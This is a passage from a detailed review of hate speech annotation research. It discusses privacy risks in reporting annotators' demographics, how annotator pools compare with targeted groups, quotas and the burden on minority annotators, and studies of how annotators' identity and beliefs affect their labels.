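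Five yes-or-no answers can form 32 combinations. If all 32 were equally likely, the chance that none of the other ten annotators shared a given person's combination would be (31/32)¹⁰, or about 73%. On average, eight of the eleven people would therefore have a unique combination.

In practice, most of these traits are less common than that. If each applied to one person in five, independently of the others, about four of the eleven would be unique on average. The chance of being unique would be about 2% for someone with none of the traits and 81% for someone with exactly two. The risk falls mainly on people from minorities, whose judgement may matter most in a hate speech dataset.

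To identify a person from a unique row, someone has to know who was on the team and something about them. Colleagues often know both. If they know that only one member is both Muslim and a non-native speaker, they can find her row and learn that she is gay. If the row is also linked to her labels, they can see how she judged every post.

Separate totals reveal much less about individual annotators. The creators of the emoji dataset reported that their team of eleven included six women and four Muslims. Anywhere from none to four of the women could be Muslim, so a reader who knows that a particular annotator is a woman cannot infer her religion. Kunilovskaya and colleagues likewise gave separate totals for the gender and academic position of their 12 annotators, and listed countries of origin without numbers. Some of these annotators were also named authors of the paper, so readers could easily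 have matched descriptions to names if the paper had described each annotator separately.

Totals can still expose people in a very small team. If a team has two annotators and both are gay, the total reveals each person's sexual orientation. A total of one may be enough for colleagues to guess who it is. Small teams may have to merge categories or omit the most sensitive details, and they can explain that choice in a sentence. Kunilovskaya and colleagues call for fuller reporting, but they make a similar exception for sensitive data that is unnecessary or unsafe to collect.

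This protection prevents researchers from linking annotators' identities to the labels they chose. Researchers can learn that four annotators were Muslim, but not whether those four labelled more anti-Muslim posts as hateful than their colleagues did.

### The case for releasing each annotator's labels

Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, argue that creators should make such comparisons possible. They distinguish four levels of detail in published datasets:

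| What the creators release | What other researchers can study |
|---|---|
| One final label per text | Only the result of a vote or an expert's decision |
| The share of annotators who chose each label | Which texts caused disagreement |
| Each anonymous annotator's labels | Whether some annotators consistently differ from the rest |
| Each annotator's labels and personal details | Whether those differences follow lines such as race or gender |

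Their main argument is that a majority vote can hide some people's views almost entirely. They measured how well each annotator agreed with the majority on eight labelling tasks in three datasets, one of which covered hate speech. When labelling whether a text expressed disgust, 27 of the 82 annotators had a kappa below 0.3 with the majority label. In the sentiment dataset, agreement was similarly low for about a third of the 1,481 annotators. Some may have misunderstood the task or worked carelessly, but if most had not, the final labels leave out a large minority's judgement.

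Prabhakaran and colleagues then tested whether this affected some groups more than others, using the sentiment dataset because it included annotators' personal details. White annotators had an average kappa of 0.42 with the majority label and Black annotators 0.37. The difference was statistically significant but small compared with the variation within each group (standard deviation about 0.26). Gender and political affiliation made no significant difference. These results concern sentiment, so they do not establish that a majority vote on hate speech disadvantages Black annotators. This kind of test would be impossible if a dataset gave only separate totals.

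Individual labels also have a technical use. Prabhakaran and colleagues cite detection methods that learn each annotator's judgements separately and combine them later. These methods can estimate how much people would disagree about a new text, without a significant loss of accuracy. They require a record of which labels came from the same person, but not that person's identity.

The privacy objection applies mainly to the fourth level. Even in a large pool, one trait can be enough to single someone out. The sentiment dataset had 1,481 annotators, but only one was non-binary, two were Middle Eastern and four were Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander. Prabhakaran and colleagues excluded every group with fewer than 50 members from their comparison because there was too little data. Linked records for the rarest groups therefore carried the greatest privacy risk but added nothing to the comparison.

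Prabhakaran and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They urge dataset creators to release individual labels, preferably anonymously, but to include annotators' personal details only "when viable to do so responsibly". For a small team, that will usually mean releasing anonymous labels and reporting demographic totals separately. With hundreds of annotators, linking labels to personal details may be acceptable if the creators use few and broad categories, merge the rarest groups and obtain consent. They could also give access only to researchers who apply, as the creators of a few hate speech datasets in Wong's review already do with the posts.

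Dataset creators can also compare groups of annotators themselves and publish only the result. In Díaz and colleagues' hypothetical toxicity project, the team collects demographics to study disagreement between groups, but takes steps to prevent anyone from linking annotators' responses to their demographics. Other researchers would then have to trust the team's analysis, and could not test for differences the team had not examined.

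## Who is in annotator pools, and how far they match the groups under attack

In the few annotator pools with published demographic breakdowns, women are often well represented, but racial, religious and sexual minorities are usually scarce. For some groups under attack, such as disabled people, nobody can check how well they are represented because the researchers did not ask annotators whether they belonged to those groups.

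### Three crowdsourced pools

Three widely used English datasets have at least a partial published breakdown of their annotators' demographics. *Social Bias Frames* (Sap, Gabriel and colleagues, 2019) covers 44,671 posts from sources such as offensive-joke forums and the white-supremacist site Stormfront. Three Mechanical Turk workers labelled each post and wrote out any stereotype it implied. For *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior* (Founta and colleagues, 2018), CrowdFlower workers sorted 80,000 tweets into abusive, hateful, normal and spam, with five judgements per tweet. *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) describes 50,070 comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter, which 11,143 Mechanical Turk workers rated on ten questions.

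| | Social Bias Frames | 2018 Twitter dataset | Measuring Hate Speech corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 55% women, 42% men, under 1% non-binary | 33% women, 67% men | 56% women, 43% men, under 1% non-binary |
| Race or ethnicity | 82% White, 4% Black, 4% Hispanic, 4% Asian | – | Over 80% White |
| Country | US and Canada only | 48% Venezuela, 10% US, 6% Egypt, 4% India | US only |
| Age | Average 36 | 62% aged 18–31 | – |
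| Education | – | 70% with a degree | Nearly half with some graduate school |
| Religion | – | – | 42% Christian, 21% atheist |
| Sexual orientation | – | – | 85% straight |
| Transgender | – | – | About 1% |

A dash means that the published breakdown has no figure.

Vidgen and Derczynski seem to have had Founta and colleagues' Twitter dataset in mind when they raised concerns about Venezuelan annotators. Founta and colleagues asked workers for their nationality, so some of the Venezuelans may have lived elsewhere. The workers came from 114 countries, but those from the ten most common countries supplied 81% of the labels. More than half reported an income below €10,000 a year. The definition of hate speech they received covered attacks based on race, religion, sexual orientation and disability, but the published profile of the workers includes none of these traits.

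The Measuring Hate Speech corpus has the fullest breakdown of its annotators, but even this only partly shows how well they match the groups under attack. Annotators could mark a comment as an attack on disabled people, but were not asked whether they were disabled themselves. The pool included fewer Muslims than Buddhists or Mormons. Sachdeva and colleagues also removed about a quarter of the annotators from the final data, for reasons such as working too fast, rating erratically or being extremely strict or lenient. The annotators whose labels were kept may therefore differ somewhat from those in the breakdown.

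A single total for all minorities does not show how well a pool matches the groups under attack. For *COBRA Frames* (2023), a dataset about how context changes the meaning of offensive statements, the researchers wanted a diverse pool and recruited 109 Mechanical Turk workers. Forty said they belonged to a minority group, a much higher share than the racial figures above suggest, but readers cannot tell how many of the 40 were Black, Muslim, gay or disabled. The pool also leaned left, with 64 liberals and 21 conservatives.

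### Who works on the platforms

Mechanical Turk supplied three of these four pools, but researchers can no longer hire from it. It once had more than 500,000 workers, according to TechRadar's *Amazon is shutting down Mechanical Turk after 21 years*, and Amazon scheduled it to close permanently on 30 September 2026. Schlosser (2026), in *‘Losing a piece of my life’*, reported that workers felt nostalgic and anxious as it shut down. Figures about its workers now help explain only the labels already in datasets.

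Figures on the demographics of Amazon Mechanical Turk workers conflict. In a 2016 Pew Research Center survey, 77% of American workers on the platform were white, compared with 65% of employed adults, and 88% were under 50, compared with 66%. CloudResearch's *Who uses Amazon MTurk*, from 2020, concluded that the workers mirrored the US population in gender, race and income but were younger. CloudResearch's business is recruiting online participants, so it has an interest in that conclusion. Some of the difference may still be real, because CloudResearch's *Five Years of Mechanical Turk Data in Five Figures* shows the white share of workers falling over time.

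The platform's average demographics are a weak guide to who labelled a particular dataset, because workers choose their own tasks. More than 80% of annotators were white in each of Social Bias Frames and the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, a higher share than in either survey.

Disabled annotators may be more common than dataset papers report. Kauffman (2026), in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, writes that Mechanical Turk work was marketed to single parents, caregivers and people with disabilities. She joined the platform in 2015, when an illness meant she had to work from home.

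Prolific, a likely replacement for academic projects, advertises more than 200,000 active participants (*Don't let participant recruitment slow your research down*). *Prolific data may misestimate some AI attitudes* provides the best available comparison of its American participants with the public. Its Prolific sample matched the census closely on age and sex, but was more liberal and less religious than a sample from the polling firm Ipsos. In the Prolific sample, 19% were Catholic and 14% were agnostic, compared with 28% and 5% in the Ipsos sample. A researcher who wants labels for religious hatred could therefore recruit a sample that matches the census on age and sex but includes too few religious people.

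### Small teams of students and researchers

Many other datasets were labelled by a few people at a university. Abercrombie, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Resources for Automated Identification of Online Gender-Based Violence*, reviewed 63 datasets that cover sexist or misogynistic abuse. People in academia, from undergraduates to the datasets' own authors, had labelled 19 of them, and crowd workers had labelled 16. For many of the others, the annotators' background was unclear.

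*ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, June 2026) describes its annotators in unusual detail. Seventeen people labelled almost 3,000 Reddit comments in six languages, with three annotators per language and one person working in both English and Dutch. University staff and doctoral candidates labelled the English and Dutch comments, and students labelled the Arabic, German, Spanish and Turkish ones. Eight of the 17 were women, 14 were 31 or younger, and two reported a sexual orientation other than heterosexual.

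Six of the 17 annotators were Muslim, a far higher share than in most Western countries, but all six labelled Arabic or Turkish. No Muslim labelled comments in German, Dutch or Spanish, and none is recorded for English, where one annotator gave no religion. The total for a multilingual pool can therefore hide a complete mismatch in one language, such as Dutch, where no Muslim judged comments attacking Muslims.

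### The groups that datasets cover

*The Unseen Targets of Hate* (Yu, Sen and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 341 papers published up to March 2022, which introduced 492 datasets. Its figures describe the researchers and the groups they chose to study, not the annotators. Of the datasets, 61% included English. Researchers based in the United States helped create 27%, and those based in India and the United Kingdom 12% each.

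Race was among the intended targets in 38% of the 492 datasets, gender in 35%, religion in 32% and sexuality in 22%. More than a third had no specific target group. Few covered hatred based on age, body image or social class. In the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, a large dataset, age and disability were the least common targets.

The 2018 Twitter dataset is in English, but only about one in ten of its annotators came from the United States, so these figures don't show that a quarter of annotators are American.

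Matching annotators to targets is difficult partly because a team can recruit only from the groups it expects to find under attack. Yu and colleagues searched 15 widely used datasets for words associated with different identities. Among the texts in which they detected a target, up to 16% concerned a kind of group that the dataset's creators had not planned for. That figure is rough, because the word list identified the right target only about two thirds of the time in a small check. In Social Bias Frames, workers named more than a thousand groups, and no team could recruit annotators from all of them.

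Annotators should be much easier to match to the group under attack when a dataset covers only one kind of abuse, but few teams appear to have tried. Abercrombie and colleagues searched 63 papers for signs that dataset creators had involved people who had experienced gender-based violence, or specialists in it. Only one paper reported whether the annotators had been victims of online abuse. The reviewers found no evidence that any team had worked with victim support organisations to make sure victims were represented.

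Some teams used gender studies students or feminist activists as expert annotators, who may know a lot about sexism without having been harassed themselves. Only nine of the datasets came with a full data statement or similar detail, so other teams may have included victims without reporting it, or without knowing.

### Three meanings of "representative"

Researchers often call a sample representative without saying whom it represents. In hate speech research, it could represent at least three groups, each suited to a different purpose.

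A pool that represents the general population is suited to finding out what a country's residents regard as hateful, for example to inform public policy. A social media company that wants to predict which posts its users will report needs a pool that resembles those users, who may be younger or more political than the public. A team that wants to know what Muslims experience as an attack, or needs annotators who recognise coded insults against them, should recruit Muslims.

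A single pool of annotators cannot represent a country's population, a platform's users and the group under attack at once when the group's share differs between the country and the platform. Suppose a minority makes up 12% of a country's population, roughly the Black share of the US population, and 20% of a platform's users. A pool of 100 annotators would need 12 members of the minority to represent the country, 20 to represent the users, and 100 to represent the group under attack.

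Matching an annotator pool to the general population works much better for some targeted groups than for others. Women are about half the population, so in a census-matched pool they provide about half the labels on misogynistic posts, but a small minority has very little influence over the labels on posts that attack it.

### How often a member of the group reads a post

The composition of the pool matters less than who reads each post. If a group makes up a share *p* of the pool and a team draws three annotators at random, the chance that none of them belongs to the group is (1 − *p*)³. The chance that at least one does is therefore

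1 − (1 − *p*)³.

Members of the group form a majority if exactly two of the three annotators belong to it, which can happen in three ways, or if all three do. The chance of that is

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³.

| Group's share of the pool | At least one of three annotators | At least two of three |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 12% | 32% | 4% |
| 20% | 49% | 10% |
| 50% | 88% | 50% |

If a group makes up 12% of the annotator pool and three annotators read each post, two thirds of the posts that attack the group would have no reader from it. Where one reader is a member, the other two can outvote that person. The group would have a majority on only one post in 25.

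Black workers made up 4% of the Social Bias Frames pool, and each post had three annotators. If every worker had labelled the same number of posts, assigned at random, about one post in nine would have had at least one Black annotator, and about one in 200 would have had two or more. The true figures could be higher or lower, because crowd workers usually label very different numbers of posts.

Hiring more annotators per post makes it more likely that at least one belongs to the group under attack, but less likely that the group has a majority. If the group makes up 12% of the pool, going from three annotators to five raises the first chance from 32% to 47% and lowers the second from 4% to 1.4%. With more annotators, the result is closer to the opinion of the pool as a whole, so a minority that disagrees is more likely to be outvoted. How much this matters depends on whether members of a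 group judge such posts differently, which the next section examines.

### Quotas

The simplest remedy is a quota, which fixes how many annotators a team recruits from each group. According to Prolific's *Product Updates*, researchers can set quotas for age range and country of residence, and can draw US or UK samples whose regional distribution matches the census. These options help researchers represent the general population, but they don't ensure that a gay annotator reads a homophobic post.

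A team can set a quota for each post instead. Suppose one of the three annotators always comes from the group under attack, and the other two are drawn at random from a pool in which that group makes up 12%. The chance that group members form a majority on a post then rises from 4% to 23%. The group's annotator is still usually outnumbered, so the quota achieves little unless the team also publishes individual labels. Abercrombie and colleagues found individual labels for only six of their 63 datasets.

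A per-post quota also requires knowing which group a post attacks before assigning it to annotators, which is easy in a dataset about misogyny but hard in a general one.

### Recruiting from the target group and recording experience

Some teams have recruited annotators with a personal or political interest in the subject. In an early example, feminist and anti-racism activists helped to label Waseem's second 2016 dataset. Activists are not a random sample of the people they speak for, and may have thought much more about sexism than most women have. Recruiting them gives a team informed annotators, but the team can't assume that their labels reflect the views of women in general.

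Schouten and colleagues asked their 17 annotators how much toxic language had targeted them, though they did not select annotators on this basis. Eleven answered "none", five reported some experience, including two who called it extensive, and one did not answer. The answers do not show whether people were targeted for their religion, gender or something else.

Asking annotators whether they have been targeted is useful because group membership is a poor proxy for having been attacked. Four of the six Muslim annotators reported no such experience, so recruiting on religion alone would have been an unreliable way to find annotators who had it.

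Schouten and colleagues published these answers and a separate table of personal details, using the same code for each person in both. This lets other researchers connect annotators' experience with their identity, but linking the records also puts the annotators' privacy at risk. Age band, gender and country alone are enough to distinguish 12 of the 17 annotators from everyone else in the group.

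### The objection from harm

Recruiting annotators from the target group exposes the people whom the content is likely to hurt most. Abercrombie and colleagues acknowledge that abusive language can traumatise victims, but still recommend that people with experience of abuse take part in every stage, including annotation.

The objection is especially serious when a team has few annotators from the group. Suppose 100 people are to label 10,000 posts attacking a minority, with three labels per post, and only four of the annotators belong to it. If the team wants one of the three labels on every post to come from a member of the minority, those four must read 2,500 posts each, while the other 96 annotators read about 208 each. The four people with most reason to find the posts painful would have about 12 times as much to read as each of the others. The loads are equal only if the minority makes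 up a third of the pool. A team that introduces a per-post quota without recruiting more members of the minority therefore adds to the load on the few it has.

The students who labelled ToxiREX could stop at any point if the material became too much. This protection is necessary, but it is weaker for people who depend on the income. Kauffman rejects the suggestion that Mechanical Turk workers simply chose low pay, and writes that she had "no meaningful choice". A worker in that position may not feel free to abandon a distressing task either.

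Annotator pools already include victims of online abuse. Abercrombie and colleagues cite a 2020 survey by two campaign groups in which 46% of women and people of marginalised genders had experienced gender-based abuse online. Even if that is an overestimate, a pool that is half women will contain many people who have been targets. A team that avoids recruiting victims will still have some among its annotators, but it won't know who they are and so can't offer them lighter loads or extra support. Some annotators may not welcome being asked about past abuse, so they should be free to skip the question.

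Excluding the target group also leaves other people to decide what counts as an attack on it. Abercrombie and colleagues draw on standpoint theory, the view that people's social position affects what they can know. They argue that in many cases only people with relevant experience can recognise subtle abuse, such as a stereotype presented as a compliment. "Only" is probably too strong, because training and good guidelines can teach outsiders to recognise some of it, but it is reasonable to expect members of the group to notice abuse that others miss.

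That argument supports asking them only about subtle posts. Most people can recognise a slur followed by a threat, so a member of the target group adds little by reading thousands of them. Keyword searches mostly find such explicit abuse. A team could have other annotators label the obvious cases and give members of the group only the ambiguous ones. If a quarter of the 10,000 posts were ambiguous, the four annotators in the example would read 625 each instead of 2,500. However, outsiders would do the sorting and may dismiss a coded insult as harmless, so members would also need to check a sample of the posts marked harmless.

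People from the target group can also influence the labels without reading much abuse, by helping to choose the categories and write the guidelines. Abercrombie and colleagues recommend including them in the research team from the start. For a dataset of mostly explicit abuse, this kind of work is probably a better use of their knowledge than routine labelling. But when the aim is to record how the group itself sees the posts, its members have to read them, and the team should recruit enough people to keep each person's share small.

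## How much an annotator's identity changes the label

Annotators from different demographic groups label posts differently, but the average gap is usually small. Even a small gap can change the majority vote on a borderline post. Most disagreement is unrelated to annotators' race, gender or age. Their beliefs, for example about racism, seem to matter more.

### Hate against one's own group

In *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2024) tested whether people are more sensitive to hate against their own group. They used the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, which records the demographics of its American annotators and the groups each post attacks. The version they analysed has about 136,000 labels from 8,472 annotators on 39,565 posts. Each label is "hate", "not hate" or "maybe".

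For each group, the researchers took the posts that attacked it and paired every label from a member with every label that a non-member had given the same post. They then calculated two figures. Prevalence is the share of pairs in which the two labels differ. Intensity measures how one-sided those differences are:

intensity = (pairs where the member is stricter − pairs where the member is more lenient) ÷ all pairs that differ.

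Suppose that out of 100 pairs, the labels match in 70, the member is stricter in 20, and the member is more lenient in 10. Prevalence is 30/100, or 0.30, and intensity is (20 − 10)/30, or 0.33. An intensity of 1 would mean that the member was stricter in every pair that differed, even if very few pairs differed.

Members and non-members differed significantly for 17 of the 29 groups, with members stricter in 11 and more lenient in six. People therefore have only a mild tendency to be more sensitive to hate against their own group. Most intensities were between −0.25 and 0.25. At 0.25, the member is stricter in five of every eight pairs that differ.

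The strongest differences involved transgender people, Mormons and the oldest age group. Some of these results are the least reliable, because the data include only 67 transgender annotators and 60 Mormons.

Giorgi and colleagues also compared annotators on posts attacking groups other than their own. They found significant differences in 1,200 of 1,950 combinations of annotator and target, far more than the roughly 100 that chance would produce if all the labels were independent. Transgender women, for example, were stricter than other people about posts attacking gay people. The labels differed in only 16% of pairs (a prevalence of 0.16), but the transgender woman was stricter in 96% of those (an intensity of 0.92).

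The researchers list 4,880 labels for that comparison, but the 67 transgender annotators, at about 16 labels each, can have supplied only about 1,100 on all subjects. The larger figure probably counts each label several times, once for every other person who judged the same post. The comparison is therefore less well supported than it looks, and a few unusually strict annotators could account for much of the result.

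Giorgi and colleagues call stricter labels "overestimates" of hate and more lenient ones "underestimates". But they compared annotators only with one another, so an annotator who "overestimates" may have recognised an insult that the others missed.

Ostrowicki and Plisiecki (2026), in *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD*, used the same corpus to examine whether white annotators and annotators of colour react to different content. They analysed 44,813 annotation records for comments attacking people of colour. The content of a comment was by far the best predictor of its hate score. Allowing its effect to differ by the annotator's race explained 1.9% of the variation that remained.

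White annotators seemed to respond more to explicit attack words, and annotators of colour to material that depends on context, such as arguments in Spanish within a community. These themes are only suggestive, because they changed when the researchers represented the words with a different language model. White annotators also gave slightly higher hate scores on average, the opposite of what one would expect if annotators were more sensitive to attacks on their own group.

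### Comparing specialised pools

For *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) recruited three pools of Americans aged 18 to 35: African Americans, LGBTQ people, and a control pool of people who were neither. Five people from each pool rated each of 25,500 comments from news sites. A third of the comments had been sampled for mentions of African Americans, a third for mentions of LGBTQ people, and the rest without regard to identity.

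On average the pools barely differed. The control pool's odds of rating a comment toxic were 0.957 times those of the LGBTQ pool, so if the LGBTQ pool called 30% of comments toxic, the control pool would call about 29% toxic. The control and African American pools did not differ significantly on toxicity. The LGBTQ and African American pools were both somewhat more likely than the control pool to see a comment as an attack on someone's identity.

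Recruitment may have narrowed these gaps. A contractor chose the people who scored highest on a test with set answers, which favours those who already share the researchers' view of toxicity. But the researchers left ambiguous examples about the two groups out of the test.

Disagreements in opposite directions also cancel out in the averages. On about 12% of comments, the average toxicity ratings of the control pool and a specialised pool differed by at least one point on a four-point scale, and the specialised pool was stricter about as often as it was more lenient. One commenter pointed out that a news story had not mentioned that the killer was black and the victims white. All the African American raters called this toxic, but none of the control raters did, apparently because they missed the insinuation. Another commenter sarcastically rewrote "love your neighbour" to exclude gay neighbours.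 No LGBTQ rater called this toxic, but four of the five control raters did, apparently because they mistook criticism of homophobia for homophobia.

These examples come from the 100 comments with the largest gaps, and some of the 12% must be due to chance. If ratings of a comment had a standard deviation of one point, two panels of five drawn from the same pool would differ by at least a point about 11% of the time. Ratings of most comments probably vary less than that, so chance is unlikely to explain all of the 12%. Goyal and colleagues do not report a comparison of two panels from one pool, which would have shown how much chance explains.

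Of the comments with large gaps between the pools, 71% mentioned an identity, compared with about half of those on which the pools agreed exactly. This fits the researchers' view that specialised pools are most useful for comments that mention an identity, but the same pattern would appear if these comments simply divided all annotators more.

### Surveys of American annotators

For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) recruited 17,280 Americans on Mechanical Turk to rate 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and the forum 4chan. Each person rated 20 comments, and five people rated each comment. The researchers deliberately included many comments that people were likely to disagree about. They then estimated how each of a rater's traits changed the odds of calling a random comment at least moderately toxic, holding the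 other traits constant.

The practical effect is easier to see with an example. Suppose someone would otherwise call 30 comments in 100 toxic:

| Trait | Change in odds | Comments called toxic, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None of those below | – | 30 |
| Religion is very important to them | × 1.84 | 44 |
| LGBTQ+ | × 1.64 | 41 |
| Has been a target of toxic content | × 1.48 | 39 |
| Racial or ethnic minority | × 1.13 | 33 |
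| Has seen others targeted | × 0.78 | 25 |

Neither gender nor being conservative rather than liberal made a significant difference. Being targeted and seeing others targeted had opposite effects, which Kumar and colleagues suggest is because targets empathise with other victims while witnesses become desensitised. However, participants answered the questions about their experience of abuse after rating the comments, so what they had just read may have affected what they remembered or counted as abuse.

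Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, recruited a smaller sample of 262 people on Prolific, matched to the US population by sex, age and race. These annotators rated the offensiveness of 1,500 Reddit comments from 1 to 5, with about nine ratings per comment. Black annotators rated the same comments 0.29 points higher on average than white annotators did. Ratings did not differ significantly by gender or level of education.

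The racial gap is less certain than the published significance tests suggest. Pei and Jurgens allowed for differences between comments but not for each person having supplied about 50 ratings. Someone who is strict about one comment is likely to be strict about the next, so 50 ratings from one person contain much less information than one rating each from 50 people. If stable differences in strictness accounted for even a tenth of the unexplained variation, the margins of error for group differences should be about 2.4 times as wide. The gap between Black and Asian annotators, for example, would then not be statistically significant.

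The age results also look noisy. Annotators aged 60 to 64 rated comments 0.31 points higher than the youngest group did, but those in their late fifties did not differ from that group.

Three of these studies permit a rough comparison. In the table below, "stricter" means more likely to see toxicity, offence or hate.

| Annotator's trait | Kumar and colleagues | Pei and Jurgens | Giorgi and colleagues |
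|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | No significant difference | Women and men alike, non-binary people more lenient | Men and non-binary people more lenient |
| Age | Under 35 stricter | 60 and over stricter | Middle-aged and older people stricter |
| Education | Advanced degree stricter | No significant difference | PhD more lenient, high school stricter |
| Sexual orientation | LGBTQ+ people stricter | – | Gay people stricter, lesbians more lenient |
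| Religion | Religious people stricter | – | Religious people stricter, atheists more lenient |

A dash means that the researchers did not report on the trait.

Religion is the only trait with consistent results wherever researchers tested it. For age and education, studies found opposite results. The three teams used different posts and asked different questions (whether a post was "toxic", "offensive" or "hateful"), so a trait that makes people stricter in one dataset may not do so in another.

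### Beliefs and attitudes

Two people of the same race, age and gender can hold opposite views on whether racism is a serious problem. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues measured such views directly in *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021). They asked 641 American workers on Mechanical Turk to rate how offensive and how racist they found 15 posts. Five of the posts expressed prejudice against Black people without slurs or swearing, such as a complaint that there is no white history month. The workers then answered questionnaires about their attitudes, including one on racist beliefs that measured denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities.

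The table shows how strongly several traits were associated with a worker's average offensiveness rating for the five anti-Black posts.

| Trait | Correlation with rating | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | 26% |
| Belief that hate speech harms its targets | 0.45 | 20% |
| Belief that offensive speech should be free | −0.39 | 16% |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | 14% |
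| Being a woman rather than a man | 0.16 | 2% |
| Being Black rather than white | 0.10 | 1% |

The correlations for gender and race were converted from published gaps of 0.32 and 0.30 standard deviations. The percentages cannot be added together, because people who hold one of these beliefs often hold others.

Workers' racist beliefs explained far more of the variation in their ratings than their race did. Black workers rated the posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average and white workers 3.59, so both groups found them clearly offensive.

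Annotators' beliefs do predict their ratings better than their race does, but this comparison somewhat overstates the difference. Someone who agrees on a questionnaire that complaints about racism are exaggerated will naturally see little wrong with a post that makes the same point, so the questionnaire and the rating partly measure the same opinion. Averaging five ratings also removes much of the random variation in single labels, so these traits would all predict an individual label less well.

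In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six raters per post. People with stronger racist beliefs again rated anti-Black posts as less offensive and less racist. Race, gender and political leaning were not significantly associated with those ratings, although the sample may have been too small to detect modest effects.

In the first study, conservatives were more lenient than liberals about anti-Black posts but stricter about swearing. Kumar and colleagues found no difference between the two groups, possibly because they studied a mixture of comments, in which these tendencies could cancel out.

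Workers' attitudes also affected how they labeled misogyny in *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, by Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues. In the study, 109 workers each labeled 30 tweets addressed to public figures who were likely to attract sexist abuse. The tweets came from a set of 140, of which the researchers had judged 50 to be hate speech. Workers also answered questionnaires on personality, moral identity and sexist attitudes. Political inclination, moral integrity, personality and sexist attitudes all had significant effects on how often workers agreed with the expert labels, and worker traits also affected how much they tagged as hate speech.

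Two of the researchers produced the expert labels, and a third, a specialist in free speech and discrimination law, settled their disagreements. "Accuracy" in this study therefore means agreement with these three people. Hettiachchi and colleagues also describe earlier German research in which 40 men and 40 women judged 400 statements about women. Men and women judged the statements consistently, especially the most extreme ones, which fits the weak results for gender elsewhere.

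*Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) found that untrained annotators' labels were associated with their stereotypes of the groups under attack, in a large US sample stratified to reflect the national population. Two further studies in the paper examined the combined labels of trained experts and the errors of software trained on those labels, and found that software can reproduce stereotypes. Training annotators may therefore not remove the influence of stereotypes they share.

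### Predicting one person's labels

Knowing an annotator's demographics usually does not make it much easier to predict what that person will label as hateful, which suggests that identity does not strongly shape labels.

Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, calculated how much of the variation in individual labels depends on the annotator's recorded traits and how much on the text. They examined ten datasets on subjective questions, four of which have already come up:

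| Dataset | Annotator's traits | The text | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | 10.6% | 24.3% | 65.1% |
| Sap and colleagues, second study | 4.5% | 56.6% | 38.9% |
| Social Bias Frames | 3.1% | 72.7% | 24.2% |
| Pei and Jurgens, offensiveness | 2.9% | 29.0% | 68.1% |

Across all ten datasets, annotators' traits explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variation in labels. Hu and Collier found that similar traits explained 72% of the variation in how Americans voted in the 2012 presidential election. The "neither" column includes the effects of inattention, chance and any annotator traits that nobody recorded.

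The highest figure comes from a dataset that records annotators' attitudes and habits as well as their demographics. This is consistent with the evidence that attitudes matter but doesn't prove it, because two datasets on other subjects reached more than 9% with demographics alone. The calculation also assumes that a trait shifts labels by the same amount on every post, so it wouldn't detect a group that is stricter about some posts and more lenient about others, a pattern Goyal and colleagues observed.

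Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) used models that predict how each annotator will label toxic content. Adding components that could learn the labelling habits of a demographic group did not significantly improve the predictions. Their title, *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, refers to the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member.

Orlikowski also led *Beyond Demographics* (2025), which trained large language models to predict individual ratings. Giving the models an annotator's gender, age, race and education did not significantly improve the predictions, but training them on that annotator's past labels helped by a relatively large margin. Those four traits were the only ones available in every dataset, so the result does not rule out a role for religion, sexual orientation or political views.

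Two 2026 papers argue that annotators' demographics can help predict hate speech labels under the right conditions. One of them, *When Does Demographic Information Help?* (Cai and Zafarani, 2026), measured the effect with AUC, a score that is 50 for random guessing and 100 for ranking every hateful text above every non-hateful one. Adding demographics raised the score from 64.73 to 66.01 in a favourable set-up but barely changed it in an unfavourable one (90.41 to 90.40). Randomly shuffled demographics gave no gain, so the improvement depended on the annotators' real traits.

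In the favourable set-up, annotators mostly agreed on the training texts but often disagreed on the test texts. This is probably because a model needs clear examples to learn from, and demographics can help only where the text is ambiguous. The gains also tended to be larger with more training data and when the test annotators' combinations of traits had appeared in training. Cai and Zafarani then designed a model that relies on demographics mainly when it is unsure about the text. With one base model, it gained 0.32 points on the Measuring Hate Speech corpus and 4.16 on Pei and Jurgens' dataset.

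The larger gain may reflect differences between individual annotators rather than between groups. For the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, the researchers tested the model on annotators it had never seen. Pei and Jurgens' dataset was too small for that, so the same 262 people appeared in both training and testing. In a pool that small, only one or two people may share a given combination of age, race, gender and education, and the model could have learned their personal habits.

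Zhang and Çöltekin dispute the earlier negative result more directly in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026). They argue that Orlikowski and colleagues tested one trait at a time and used a design that needs more labels per person than crowdsourced datasets provide. Their own model combines many traits, such as education, politics, age, gender, race and sexuality. On hate speech, it raised the F1 score from 0.415 to 0.725. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model finds more of the hateful texts with fewer false alarms.

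Most of this improvement disappears with a better baseline. The model that scored 0.415 used only the text, and Zhang and Çöltekin had trained it on majority votes but tested it on individual labels. When they used either of two other common ways of representing the text, the text-only model scored about 0.70 and demographics added about 0.01. Gains on toxic comments were somewhat larger, at 0.03 to 0.04. The training and test texts were different, but many of the same annotators labelled both, so the model with demographics could also have identified individuals from their combinations of traits.

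The 2026 results therefore soften the earlier conclusion without overturning it. Demographics can improve predictions for disputed posts, usually by a little.

### How a small gap can reverse a majority vote

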